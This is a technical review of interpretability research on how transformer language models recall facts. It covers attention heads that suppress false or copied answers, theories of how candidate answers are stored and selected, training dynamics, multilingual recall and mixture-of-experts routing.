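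Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the two heads' attention from the last token to "Google" by a factor $\alpha$, leaving their other attention weights unchanged. If $j$ is the position of "Google", a head's contribution to the logit of word $v$ becomes

$$c'_h(v) = c_h(v) + (\alpha - 1)\,c_{h,j}(v)$$

Setting $\alpha = 5$ lowers the logit of "Google" by roughly another 8.7, if all of the heads' usual effect on it comes from that position and other components don't react. The share of correct answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

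These heads can therefore make the right answer the top prediction without retrieving it, because they lower the score of "Google". Other components must already have given the right answer a fairly high score, or some other word would become the top prediction instead.

### Do these heads suppress copies or falsehoods?

Ortu and colleagues describe the heads as suppressing the false answer. McDougall and colleagues say L10H7 suppresses copying in general, whether or not the copied word is false. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations against each other in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, a reproducibility study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

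They reproduced most of Ortu and colleagues' results. For GPT-2, though, $\alpha = 10$ worked slightly better than 5, giving 5,274 right answers out of 10,000 instead of 5,032. Changing randomly chosen heads in the same layers by similar amounts had little effect. They did not rerun Yu and colleagues' experiment on capitals.

To separate the two explanations, one experiment replaced the false statement with a true one, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppress only falsehoods, strengthening them should do little harm here. But the share of right answers fell below 90% in GPT-2 at $\alpha = 5$ and below 70% at $\alpha = 10$. In Pythia-6.9B it also fell below 70% at $\alpha = 10$, and the model mostly wrote "the" or "also" instead.

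This favours general copy suppression, although the test pushes the heads well outside their normal range. An attention weight can't normally exceed 1, but multiplying a weight of 0.4 by 5 gives 2. L10H7's learned weights provide separate evidence. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended to each token in GPT-2's vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores the head would lower most. The case for the Pythia heads depends more on the artificial test.

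Campregher and colleagues also confirmed that a head's role can depend on the topic. In Pythia-6.9B, head L24H5 favours the false answer when the answer is a place and the right one when it is a language. Its average effect across the dataset is close to zero, so a study that reported only averages would miss it. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found a similar problem in Gemma-2b, where two of the four strongest "context heads" had the opposite effect when a coherent passage, instead of a single sentence, presented the false answer. "Memory head" and "context head" therefore describe what a head does on a set of prompts, which may not be its general function.

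### When the right answer is also in the prompt

Many of the prompts in these experiments don't test memory well because the subject contains the right answer, as in "Nintendo DS Lite". Campregher and colleagues found that this was true of 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. With $\alpha = 10$, GPT-2 gave the right answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the rest, where it gave neither the right answer nor the rival 45% of the time. In Pythia-6.9B, the gap was much smaller, and strengthening the heads raised the share of right answers on prompts without such hints from about 30% to 40%.

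Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, also found that GPT-2 ranked the right answer first on just 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts without the false statement, even though Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model could recall. Pythia-6.9B ranked the right answer first on 9,137. Dotsinski and colleagues selected the prompts again and still reproduced the main findings in both models.

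They also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" The table shows how GPT-2's answers changed when they multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by 5. They kept only prompts on which the unmodified model gave one of the two answers, so the "neither" column starts at zero.

| Prompt | Right answer | False answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
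| Repeated sentence, unmodified | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence, heads strengthened | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question, unmodified | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question, heads strengthened | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

Asking a question raised the share of right answers from 5% to 50% without any change to the model. Much of the false answer's advantage therefore came from repeating the sentence. In the last two rows, strengthening the heads removed 1,996 false answers but added only 593 right ones. If the right answer had always been a close second, nearly all of the lost false answers should have become right ones. The intervention may also have damaged the model's predictions in other ways, so 593 is probably a low estimate of how often the right answer was second.

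In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, neither strengthening the two heads that most favoured the right answer nor switching off the main head that favoured the false one had much effect. Right answers rose from 15% to at most 22%. Either no small group of heads controls the outcome in that model, or the logit lens didn't reveal it.

### Where the two answers come from

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) used attention knockout to trace where GPT-2 XL and GPT-J get each answer. Their prompts had the form "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" When the model answered "Paris", blocking the last token's attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, and blocking its attention to the first "France" made "Paris" less likely. So the last token appears to copy "Rome" directly and to retrieve "Paris" from the vector at "France".

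The first "France" is a convenient source because it comes before "Rome", so the false statement can't have affected its vector. The second "France" comes after "Rome" and may hold less of the memorised fact. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) compares entities named in text with entities shown in images. It reports that, for text, early attention from the entity's tokens to the surrounding context weakened the MLPs that would otherwise have promoted the memorised answer. So a rival in the prompt can weaken the right answer before anything reaches the prediction position.

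Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL both a true and a false statement about the capital. It chose the true answer 97.6% of the time, but the knockout results suggested that it now copied "Paris" from the prompt instead of retrieving it from "France". A model may therefore copy a correct answer from the prompt even when it knows that answer well.

These experiments are good evidence that an answer can gain a high score at the prediction position without becoming the model's output, but much weaker evidence that attention retrieves several answers from memory. The score for "London" rises after a false statement about Poland because heads can copy a word they attend to, and they could also copy a word that is not a capital. Warsaw is retrieved and London is copied, so the result is compatible with attention retrieving only the requested answer. In the Colosseum prompt, by contrast, Spain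 and Egypt do not appear in the text, so attention could raise their scores only through what the model learned in training.

Scoring a third capital would make the same prompts more informative. Yu, Ortu, Campregher and their colleagues scored only the memorised answer and the one in the prompt. If Berlin, which appears in neither sentence, also rose well above unrelated words of similar frequency, its rise would have to come from the relation or from overlap with the other two cities' vectors. Comparing prompts with and without the false statement would show how much of Berlin's rise depended on copying London.

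## Why would a network carry answers it will not give?

Training penalises a language model only for giving the correct next word too low a probability, and probabilities depend on the differences between logits. If the answer is Italy, a wrong candidate such as Spain or Egypt whose logit is 10 lower is about 22,000 times less likely, whether its own logit is 2 or 20. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this is partly why models raise the logits of wrong candidates along with that of the right one.

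### Wrong answers cost little when the right one is well ahead

Suppose a vocabulary of 50,000 words includes 195 countries and 101 words associated with the Colosseum, and only Italy is in both groups (these numbers are invented). One part of the network raises the score of every country by a fixed amount, and another raises the score of every word associated with the Colosseum by the same amount.

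| Invented example | Italy | Each other country | Each other associated word | Everything else | Probability of Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation part alone, strength 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Subject part alone, strength 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Both parts, strength 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 19% |
| Both parts, strength 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 98.7% |

Either part alone leaves Italy tied with a hundred or more other candidates. Between the last two rows, Spain's logit doubles from 5 to 10, but Italy's lead also doubles, so Italy becomes almost certain.

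The number of rivals also matters. If $n$ rivals each trail the right answer by $\Delta$, and everything else is negligible, the right answer's probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-\Delta}}$$

To reach 99% probability, the right answer needs a logit lead of 4.6 over one rival, 9.9 over each of 194 rivals, or 18.4 over each of a million. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of rivals, so a network can carry a long list of candidates, though a longer list still requires a larger lead.

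The divisible-by-6 network that Chughtai and colleagues describe works the same way. Its score of 0.5 for the number 6 gives "yes" a probability of only 62%. Multiplying every score by 10 raises this to 99.3%. The number 4, which is divisible by 2 but not by 3, then has a "yes" probability of 0.7%.

Wrong candidates do little harm, which explains why training would tolerate them but not why they arise. Chughtai and colleagues speculate, without testing the idea, that several simple circuits are easier for a model than one complicated circuit, and that adding their outputs takes fewer consecutive steps. In the table, no component needs information about both the subject and the relation.

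### A stack of answers in each subject's vector

Ravfogel and colleagues give a different reason, that a network can store facts compactly by putting all of a subject's answers into that subject's vector. Their theory covers $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. Each relation matches the subjects one-to-one with the same pool of $N$ answers, so one answer can be correct for several relations.

Their Theorem 4.1 shows that a one-layer transformer can answer every such question correctly with vectors of dimension

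$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

and a three-layer MLP whose width grows in proportion to $R\log N$. Each answer has a code of $6\log_2 N$ entries, all either 1 or −1. A subject's vector stacks the codes of its $R$ answers, and the last entry is reserved for the number of the relation. With 16 subjects and 2 relations, each code has 24 entries, so $d = 2 \times 24 + 1 = 49$.

With 16 answers, the codes save no space, because giving each answer its own coordinate would take only 16 entries per block. The codes become shorter once there are about 30 answers. With 4,096 answers, a block needs 72 entries instead of 4,096.

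Suppose that relation 1 is "country" and relation 2 is "city". The Colosseum's vector contains the code for Italy followed by the code for Rome. Attention adds this vector to the relation's vector, which is zero except for its number, $j$. For block $\ell$, the MLP calculates $f_\ell(j) = 2|j - \ell|$, which is 0 for the requested block and at least 2 for the others. It then transforms each entry $v$ of the block into

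$$[v - f_\ell(j)]_+ - [-v - f_\ell(j)]_+$$

where $[z]_+$ means $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When $f_\ell(j) = 0$, this gives back $v$. When $f_\ell(j)$ is 2 or more, both brackets are zero and the block disappears. A question about the city therefore erases Italy and keeps Rome.

A logit lens would misrepresent this network. An answer's own vector has its code in the first block and zeros elsewhere, so comparing the stack with the answers' vectors uses only the first block. In the example with 16 answers, Italy would score 24 and every other answer at most 18, even when the question asks for the city and the stack contains Rome.

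The theorem also has a version without an MLP, in which attention selects the answer. It uses one head per relation and slightly longer vectors, with $d = 6R\log_2 N + 6\log_2 R + 1$, or 55 in the small example. The "city" head copies only the second block. It attends from the relation's token to the Colosseum if the relation is "city", and otherwise to the relation's own token, where that block is empty. When the relation is "city", attention therefore writes only Rome, as in claim 1. The same subject vector is thus compatible with attention that delivers every answer or only one.

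### Swapping the facts under a frozen MLP

To see whether training produces such a network, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. The models learned every fact with vectors of 128 dimensions, fewer than the 1,153 that the theorem gives for 16 relations. When the researchers fixed the subjects' input vectors at random values, the same task required at least 512 dimensions.

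They then tested whether the MLP had memorised the facts or learned to select answers from a stack. For each relation, they fitted a linear map that reads the answer from the subject's vector. They froze the trained model, drew new random facts, and calculated new subject vectors from which the same maps would read the new answers. The frozen MLP achieved what they describe as substantial accuracy on the new facts, whereas an MLP that had memorised the old facts should have performed at chance. In models whose input vectors had been random and fixed during training, the same procedure gave accuracy near chance.

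This is strong evidence that the MLP had become a general selector. However, the models could not use attention to select answers with one head for each relation, because they had a single head that gave every token equal weight. The result is therefore not evidence that training prefers MLPs to attention for selection. Ravfogel and colleagues report similar results when the head could learn its attention weights, but the theorem's version of selection by attention needs several heads.

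When the vectors had too few dimensions, the model sometimes output one of the extra answers instead of the right one. With 48 dimensions and 16 relations, it was right 59% of the time, and 84% of its errors were the right subject's answer to a different relation. If the errors were random, only 0.37% would be of this kind. On average, the model gave 36% of the probability to the right answer and 34% to the subject's other answers combined. This resembles the misfiring subject heads in Pythia.

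The evidence from pretrained models is more limited. On T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to facts, Ravfogel and colleagues' linear maps from subjects to answers ranked the right answer first for 53% to 55% of the facts that three Llama and Qwen models knew. Always guessing the most common answer would be right 14% to 18% of the time. The answers were usually easiest to read in the second half of the network. The subjects' vectors evidently contain answers to several relations, but these tests can't show whether attention copies all of them to the prediction position or whether an MLP then selects one.

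The stack also holds only members of S, the subject set. The Colosseum's vector can contain Italy and Rome, but the theory gives no reason for it to contain Spain or Egypt. If attention raises the scores of those countries, something else has to explain it.

### Adding two lists

An older theory does include Spain and Egypt. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2025) treats a network's weight matrices as associative memories, which return a stored output vector when given the matching input vector. In this theory, the words' own vectors are random and fixed, so the weights must store all the facts.

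They prove that a one-layer transformer can store facts in two ways. In the first, attention does everything. One head reads the subject and writes the sum of the vectors for all its answers, while another reads the relation and writes the same kind of sum for all of the relation's answers. If $A_s$ and $A_r$ are the two lists and $\phi(a)$ is the vector of answer $a$, attention writes

$$\sum_{a \in A_s} \phi(a) + \sum_{a \in A_r} \phi(a)$$

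Rome and Spain each score about 1, while Italy scores about 2 because it is on both lists. This is the simplest form of the additive account of Pythia. In the second way, attention writes only the subject and relation vectors, and an MLP looks up the answer for that pair, as in argument passing.

| Construction | Where the facts are | What attention writes at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues, attention only | Attention weights | All the subject's answers and all the relation's answers |
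| Nichani and colleagues, with MLP | MLP weights | The subject and the relation |
| Ravfogel and colleagues, with MLP | Subject vectors | The subject's answers and the relation's number |
| Ravfogel and colleagues, attention only | Subject vectors | The requested answer |

All four constructions answer every question correctly, so correct recall doesn't show what attention writes. When Nichani and colleagues trained small transformers on 1,024 facts, more attention parameters could make up for fewer MLP parameters, and vice versa, as long as attention had enough parameters to find the subject and relation among irrelevant words.

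To write lists in the attention-only version, the vectors must have roughly as many dimensions as the longest list has entries. A list of 195 countries would easily fit in a modern model, but a list of the hundreds of thousands of people who appear as spouses in Wikidata would not. If real models write lists at all, they probably do so mainly for relations with few possible answers.

The method also fails when two relations share answers. Nichani and colleagues assume that relations never share answers, so that the two lists overlap in exactly one word. For Marie Curie's country of birth, Poland and France each appear on both lists, so each would score 2. The theory leaves out questions with several correct answers, such as "name a city in France", so it does not address claim 4.

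### How an MLP can break the tie

In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) construct an MLP that handles shared answers. Along with neurons for recovering subjects and relations, it has a neuron for each pairing of a subject with an answer. Each of these pair neurons adds 1 if the input contains its subject and 1 if the input contains a relation that links its subject to its answer. It then squares the total and adds the result to its answer's score.

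For Curie and "was born in", the Curie–Poland neuron matches both the subject and the relation, so Poland scores $2^2 = 4$. The Curie–France neuron matches only the subject, and the neuron for the person born in France matches only the relation. (In this artificial world, each country has exactly one such person.) France therefore scores $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. Without the squaring, the two countries would still tie at 2.

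The published proof gives wrong answers a score of 1, but the weights it specifies produce 2. Either way, wrong answers keep a positive score even though the MLP always ranks the right one first. Every wrong answer gets the same 2, including countries with no connection to Curie, so the scores don't identify likely candidates. Words for subjects and relations get 1. The MLP raises the score of every answer and then adds a bonus for the right one. Attention supplies only the subject, so a positive score for France after the MLP would not be evidence that attention had written it.

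With eight possible answers, softmax would turn a lead of 2 into a probability of only 51% for Poland. The researchers therefore divide the scores by a small number, the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.05, which they used in some experiments with eight answers, the lead becomes 40. More possible answers require a larger lead, and the researchers' main theorem also requires a lower temperature as the number of answers grows.

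### Learning the relation before the subject

The order in which a network learns may also lead it to carry lists of candidates. Nichani and colleagues trained a simplified attention layer on 16 subjects and 4 relations, each relation with its own 8 possible answers. At first, the model spread its probability evenly over all 32 answers, giving a loss of $\ln 32 \approx 3.47$. The loss then levelled off at $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, the loss of a model that recognises the relation and spreads its probability evenly over that relation's answers. The model learned which answer belonged to which subject only later.

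They call the middle period a hallucination stage, because a model would then answer "What is the capital of France?" with a random capital. They prove that the stage occurs when subjects greatly outnumber relations. Their experiment had far fewer subjects than the proof assumes, so the stage seems to occur under more conditions than the theorem covers.

This model can only answer by adding one part from the subject and one from the relation. It has no MLP, and its attention always starts from the same end-of-sequence token, so the subject's contribution can't depend on the relation. The experiment therefore can't show that training would lead to adding lists if other methods were possible.

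A more realistic model went through the same stage. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented biographies that gave each person's birthplace, university, employer and three other facts. They tested its knowledge of each person on sentences it had not seen about that person. The model quickly learned how common each answer was overall, then made almost no progress for a long time before it began learning about individuals. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

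To see what changed during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention weights copied from a later stage. The plateau disappeared when they used weights from after it. Weights from very early in training were worse than untrained ones, probably because they directed more attention to words for the type of fact than to the person's name. Attention to the name increased during the plateau. This suggests that the model first learns to use the relation and then has to redirect its attention to the subject.

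*Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) shows that Nichani and colleagues' simplified model doesn't always learn relations before subjects. When there are more subjects than relations, each subject appears in fewer training examples than each relation. Under ordinary gradient descent, the subjects then take about $\sqrt{S/R}$ times as long to learn as the relations, where $S$ is the number of subjects and $R$ the number of relations. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, they took about twice as long. An idealised version of Muon, a newer training method that balances the directions in which weights change, reduces the factor to about 1. For an idealised version of Adam, a more established method, the result depends on how the words are represented, and the order can reverse. Zucchet and colleagues used a variant of Adam, and their model still learned the relation first.

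If a network already raises the scores of all capitals before it can identify France's, training only has to add something that favours Paris. Once Paris scores well above the other capitals, softmax gives them little probability, so training does little to lower their scores. Relation heads could plausibly have developed this way, but Zucchet and colleagues measured loss and accuracy, which can't show whether the network still raises the scores of all capitals after it learns the right one.

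### When the model knows the relation but not the subject

Raising the probability of every possible answer also helps when a model has never learned the fact. Spreading probability evenly over 195 countries gives a loss of 5.3, compared with 10.8 for spreading it evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

However, trained models don't always fall back on such an even spread. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, the model became overconfident about people it had never seen as soon as it began to learn about individuals.

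Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, compared several kinds of prediction in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They counted an answer as exact recall if it was correct, consistent and about a well-known subject, and if no obvious shortcut could have produced it. They counted an answer as a guess if it was of the right type but changed when they reworded the question. To find heuristics, they invented people and kept the cases where the model still answered consistently. The model might infer a nationality from a name, or complete "was born in" with London whoever the person was.

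They also included ordinary text that did not ask for a fact. The table shows how much the predicted word's probability fell in GPT-2 XL when they blocked the last token's attention to different parts of the prompt.

| Type of prediction | Subject blocked | Other tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | Almost no drop | 20% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

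For invented people, blocking the subject made almost no difference, and the answer seemed to come from the MLPs at the last token. This fits Chughtai and colleagues' finding that those MLPs raise many of a relation's answers whoever the subject is. The result also suggests that most of these predictions came from the wording of the question, since inferring a nationality from a name would require information from the subject. For guesses, Saynova and colleagues propose that late MLPs at the last token combine relation and subject information to raise the answer.

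The researchers tracked only the predicted word, so they can't say whether London rose alone or along with Paris and Berlin. Their exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 facts, and the results changed somewhat depending on whether they chose high- or low-probability predictions.

Among the 1,209 prompts that Geva and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL, Saynova and colleagues found 510 that the model could probably answer with a shortcut and 365 about subjects too obscure for it to have memorised the fact. Early-layer attention to the relation mattered less for exact recall than for guesswork, so some of its apparent importance in Geva and colleagues' experiments may come from prompts on which the model was guessing.

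## Does the division of labour hold across models, languages and training?

Most of the detailed evidence so far comes from English prompts and fully trained models in the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Later studies have varied the model, the language and the stage of training. They measure different things, sometimes under the same name, so their results can seem to agree more than they do.

### Early attention in Qwen

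Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. For each model, they took 100 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly and added noise to the subject's tokens. They then used two interventions at the subject's last token:

- **Restoration.** They gave one attention layer or MLP its noise-free output back and measured how much the right answer's probability rose.
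- **Severing.** They restored the subject's vector, held an attention layer or MLP at its noisy output, and measured how much of the recovery disappeared.

In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring early MLPs helped most. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built from Qwen, restoring early attention also helped a lot, especially in the fourth layer. But when the researchers severed the layers that had seemed most important, attention hardly mattered in either Qwen model.

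| Model | Recovery lost by severing MLPs | Recovery lost by severing attention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek model built from Qwen (1.5B) | 84% | about 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |

Choe and colleagues argue that the disagreement arises because severing doesn't fully suppress attention. Information can take another path around a severed attention layer, but not around a severed MLP, because an MLP works on one token at a time.

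Both tests could also be right. Severing starts from a restored vector, which may already contain what early attention delivered. If attention supplies the input for a lookup that the MLPs perform, restoring attention would help, but severing it afterwards would do little. Google DeepMind's team found this arrangement in Pythia-2.8b, where early attention assembles athletes' names for the MLPs. But Choe and colleagues found that early attention still mattered more in the Qwen models than in GPT-2 XL when the subject was a single token, so assembling a name can't be the whole explanation.

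A third test set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention greatly reduced this count in the two Qwen models, while GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B depended more on early MLPs. This supports a role for attention in Qwen, but zeroing five layers is a severe intervention, and the count measures associations with the subject rather than correct answers.

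The model family doesn't reliably predict the result either. In the third test, Llama-3.2-3B depended on early attention, unlike Llama-3.1-8B, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built from Qwen gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues compared MLP width, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the differences.

All three tests concern the subject's last token, so they don't show what attention writes at the prediction position. They suggest that attention may do more of the enrichment in some models, but Qwen could enrich its subjects differently from GPT-2 and still extract answers in the same way.

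### The same question in six languages

*Paths Not Taken* examined the prediction position directly in Llama-3.2-3B, using 477 facts in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The researchers blocked the last token's attention to the subject or the relation, six layers at a time. In English and the other languages, the largest losses came from layers 10 to 20 of the model's 28.

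The heads also overlap across languages. For each relation, the researchers removed the five heads that mattered most in English. This clearly harmed the answers that the model had got right in other languages but had little effect on those it had got wrong. The model therefore seems to use the same heads when it succeeds in Japanese or French, and to use them too little when it fails.

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found a similar order by moving the last token's vector between prompts. In the middle layers, that vector carried the relation and the language of the answer, but not yet the answer.

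In Llama-3.2-3B, the answer often appears in English before it appears in the prompt's language. For a Japanese prompt that the model completes correctly, the logit lens typically ranks the English answer first around layer 21 and the Japanese one first only in the last few layers. The table groups all 2,385 non-English prompts by whether the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21.

| Logit lens at layer 21 | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
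|---|---|---|
| Correct English answer on top | 385 | 407 |
| Something else on top | 123 | 1,470 |

The researchers treat the 407 errors in the first row as failures of translation and the 1,470 in the second, 78% of all errors, as failures of recall. But the split depends heavily on the layer. At layer 26, the correct English answer was on top in 957 of the errors, or 51%. Some of that increase may come from lenient scoring, which accepted a token that was only part of the answer. The model also gave 123 right answers without the English answer on top at layer 21, so the English stage isn't always visible.

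To repair translation, the researchers averaged the last token's vectors over prompts that asked for a translation, subtracted the average for factual questions, and added the difference in a late layer. To repair recall, they averaged the vectors from prompts with five worked examples and added twice the average at layer 3. Each repair used one vector for all relations and languages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on test prompts.

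| Language | Unmodified | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

The model evidently stored many answers that it hadn't produced in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The recall vector also improved English results by 11 points, so it probably supplies a general signal to answer with a fact, as worked examples do, rather than only correcting a problem with other languages. After the researchers added it, attention layers more often ranked the correct English answer first. This supports the view that attention can extract the requested answer, but the researchers didn't measure whether wrong answers rose too.

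At layer 16, a word for the relation, such as "currency", ranked first for 32.65% of non-English prompts, compared with 43.3% in English. This result shows that the topic reaches the last token in several languages. It can't show whether a list of currencies does too, because the scoring rules excluded candidate answers such as "yen".

### How heads change during training

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the 1,024 attention heads of OLMo-7B through 40 checkpoints and the finished model. For each token in a sentence stating a fact, they worked backwards from the model's prediction and kept only the connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. The heads that remained formed the circuit for that token.

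They then classed each head by how often it appeared in these circuits, using a cut-off of 10%. A head that qualified for several roles received the broadest one. (The entity and inactive counts below follow from the reported totals.)

| Role | Where the head appears | Early in training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Across all tokens | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | On subject and answer tokens | 0 | 13 |
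| Relation-answer | On answers to one relation | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-answer | On the answer to one fact | 11 | 99 |
| Inactive | Below the cut-off for every role | 911 | 601 |

The model relied mostly on general heads at first and added specialised ones later. Individual heads often changed roles, especially in the early and late layers. The set of fact-answer heads was the least stable, with an overlap of 0.2 between the last checkpoint and the finished model (1 would mean identical sets). But those two models are about 1.9 trillion training tokens apart, more than twice the training before the last checkpoint. A head can also count as a fact-answer head by appearing in the circuit for a single fact, so small changes can move it in or out of the class.

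The MLPs looked more stable, and most kept a general role. Hakimi and colleagues caution that they used a much higher cut-off for MLPs and treated each layer's thousands of neurons as one unit, which makes a general role more likely.

The model learned facts about locations earlier than facts about names (of authors, company heads and film directors). It reached 80% accuracy on locations after roughly 100 billion tokens, but needed roughly 290 billion for names. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names took longer because the training data contains many more prominent people than prominent places, so the model has more candidates to tell apart.

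The number of candidate answers may matter more than whether they are places. The "location" group also includes athletes' sports and countries' official languages, which have few candidates. The name group has only three relations and 47 facts, so one difficult relation could greatly affect its average.

From about the 13th checkpoint, the right name was among the ten highest-scoring tokens much more often than it ranked first. Hakimi and colleagues infer that the model had already found relevant candidates and still had to learn to rank them. This would fit a network that raises the scores of many names before it can pick one, but they didn't report what the other nine tokens were. They also tested the whole model's output, so the candidates could have come from the MLPs rather than attention.

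### Which heads appear as a model learns new facts?

*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* studied later training that teaches new facts to a finished model. The researchers trained four small models on biographies of 50,000 people. Four-fifths of the people were invented, and the rest were celebrities with invented facts. At each stage, they selected the connections that mattered most for recall, keeping enough to preserve over 70% of the model's performance.

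They calculated how evenly importance was spread over these connections:

$$H = -\sum_e P(e)\log P(e)$$

where $P(e)$ is connection $e$'s share of the total importance. $H$ fell quickly at first and then more slowly, which means that a few connections became dominant early on. The slowdown came after 7 passes through the data in GPT-2 small and after 4 in GPT-2 medium.

Before that point, the share of subject heads (which the study calls mover heads) in the circuit rose from almost zero, the share of relation heads fell, and the share of mixed heads ("mixture heads" in the study) stayed steady. After it, all three shares were stable. The researchers conclude that the middle and upper layers first learn to extract facts from the subject, and that the lower layers then enrich the subject's vector.

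The method of counting could produce much of this pattern. The study sorts heads into the three types by the 10-to-1 ratio from Chughtai and colleagues, not by what the heads attend to. In an invented example, a head initially adds 0.01 to the right answer from an unfamiliar name and 0.5 from the relation, so it counts as a relation head. If training raises the subject's contribution to 6, that is 12 times the relation's, and the head now counts as a mover head even though what it writes from the relation hasn't changed. A fall in the number of relation heads therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped raising many answers.

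The study also ignores the ratio's sign, so a head that lowers the right answer's score can count as a mover or relation head.

### When a router chooses the MLP

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In these models, attention can also affect an answer by changing which experts process the last token.

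Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, found evidence that attention influences expert routing in Qwen 1.5-MoE. Suppressing one attention head in layer 19 lowered the router's average preference for its top four experts by 54% and the model's score for ranking the right answer by 29%. Forcing the router to use one particular expert brought the score to 85% of its original value. They don't report the effect of suppressing a random head, so the size of the drop is hard to judge.

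They also measured how much attention and the MLPs each raised the right answer's log probability in three mixture-of-experts models and three models without experts. The MLPs contributed more in all six. The contributions in Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model (6.79 from MLPs and 3.03 from attention), were very close to those in Mistral-7B, which has no experts (6.74 and 2.96), so using experts doesn't necessarily change the balance.

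Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, tested what the experts add at the last token, where the model predicts the answer. They added noise to the subject, restored one layer's expert output at that token, and measured the right answer's lead over one wrong answer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring layer 44 of 48 raised the lead by 0.90 on average, and a single expert accounted for about half of the gain. In Mixtral, restoring layer 19 of 32 raised the lead by 0.46, but the effect depended on the pair of experts the router had chosen, not on a single expert.

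The Qwen3 expert's contribution was specific to the fact. Restoring it raised the lead by 0.46, while inserting its contribution from another fact lowered the lead by 0.03. In Pythia-2.8b, by contrast, swapping the MLPs' outputs between athletes didn't reduce average performance on sports. In Qwen3, the MLPs at the prediction position may therefore do more than raise a general set of answers, which would fit argument passing better than the simplest additive account. But Lu and colleagues didn't test attention's output, and restoring the expert never made the right answer the top prediction.

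### Which findings have been replicated?

The route that information takes has the broadest support. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) tested four architectures and eight kinds of prompt, including factual questions, plurals and verb tenses. In all of them, the relation began to control the output from the last token in the middle layers, and the particular subject only in late layers. Together with the knockout results in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and the vectors that Wang and colleagues moved between prompts in Mistral, these results make it unlikely that the order is peculiar to one model.

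Support for relation heads is narrower than the number of studies suggests, because the name covers several things.

| Source | What qualifies a head |
|---|---|
| Chughtai and colleagues | The right answer's score comes mainly from the relation tokens |
| Elhelo and Geva | Its weights map subjects to answers, such as France to Paris |
| Hakimi and colleagues ("relation-answer") | It takes part in answers to one relation but seldom elsewhere |

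Elhelo and Geva found relation heads, which map a subject to its answer (France to Paris, for example), in every model they tested, mostly in the middle and upper layers. These are closer to what Chughtai and colleagues call subject heads. The relation-answer heads in OLMo-7B could read from the subject, the relation or both. Popovič and Färber showed that probes can recover the relation from head outputs in Llama and Qwen, but this doesn't identify heads that use only the relation to influence the answer. Direct evidence for such heads still comes mainly from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, and even in Pythia-6.9b the most important one also carries information about the subject.

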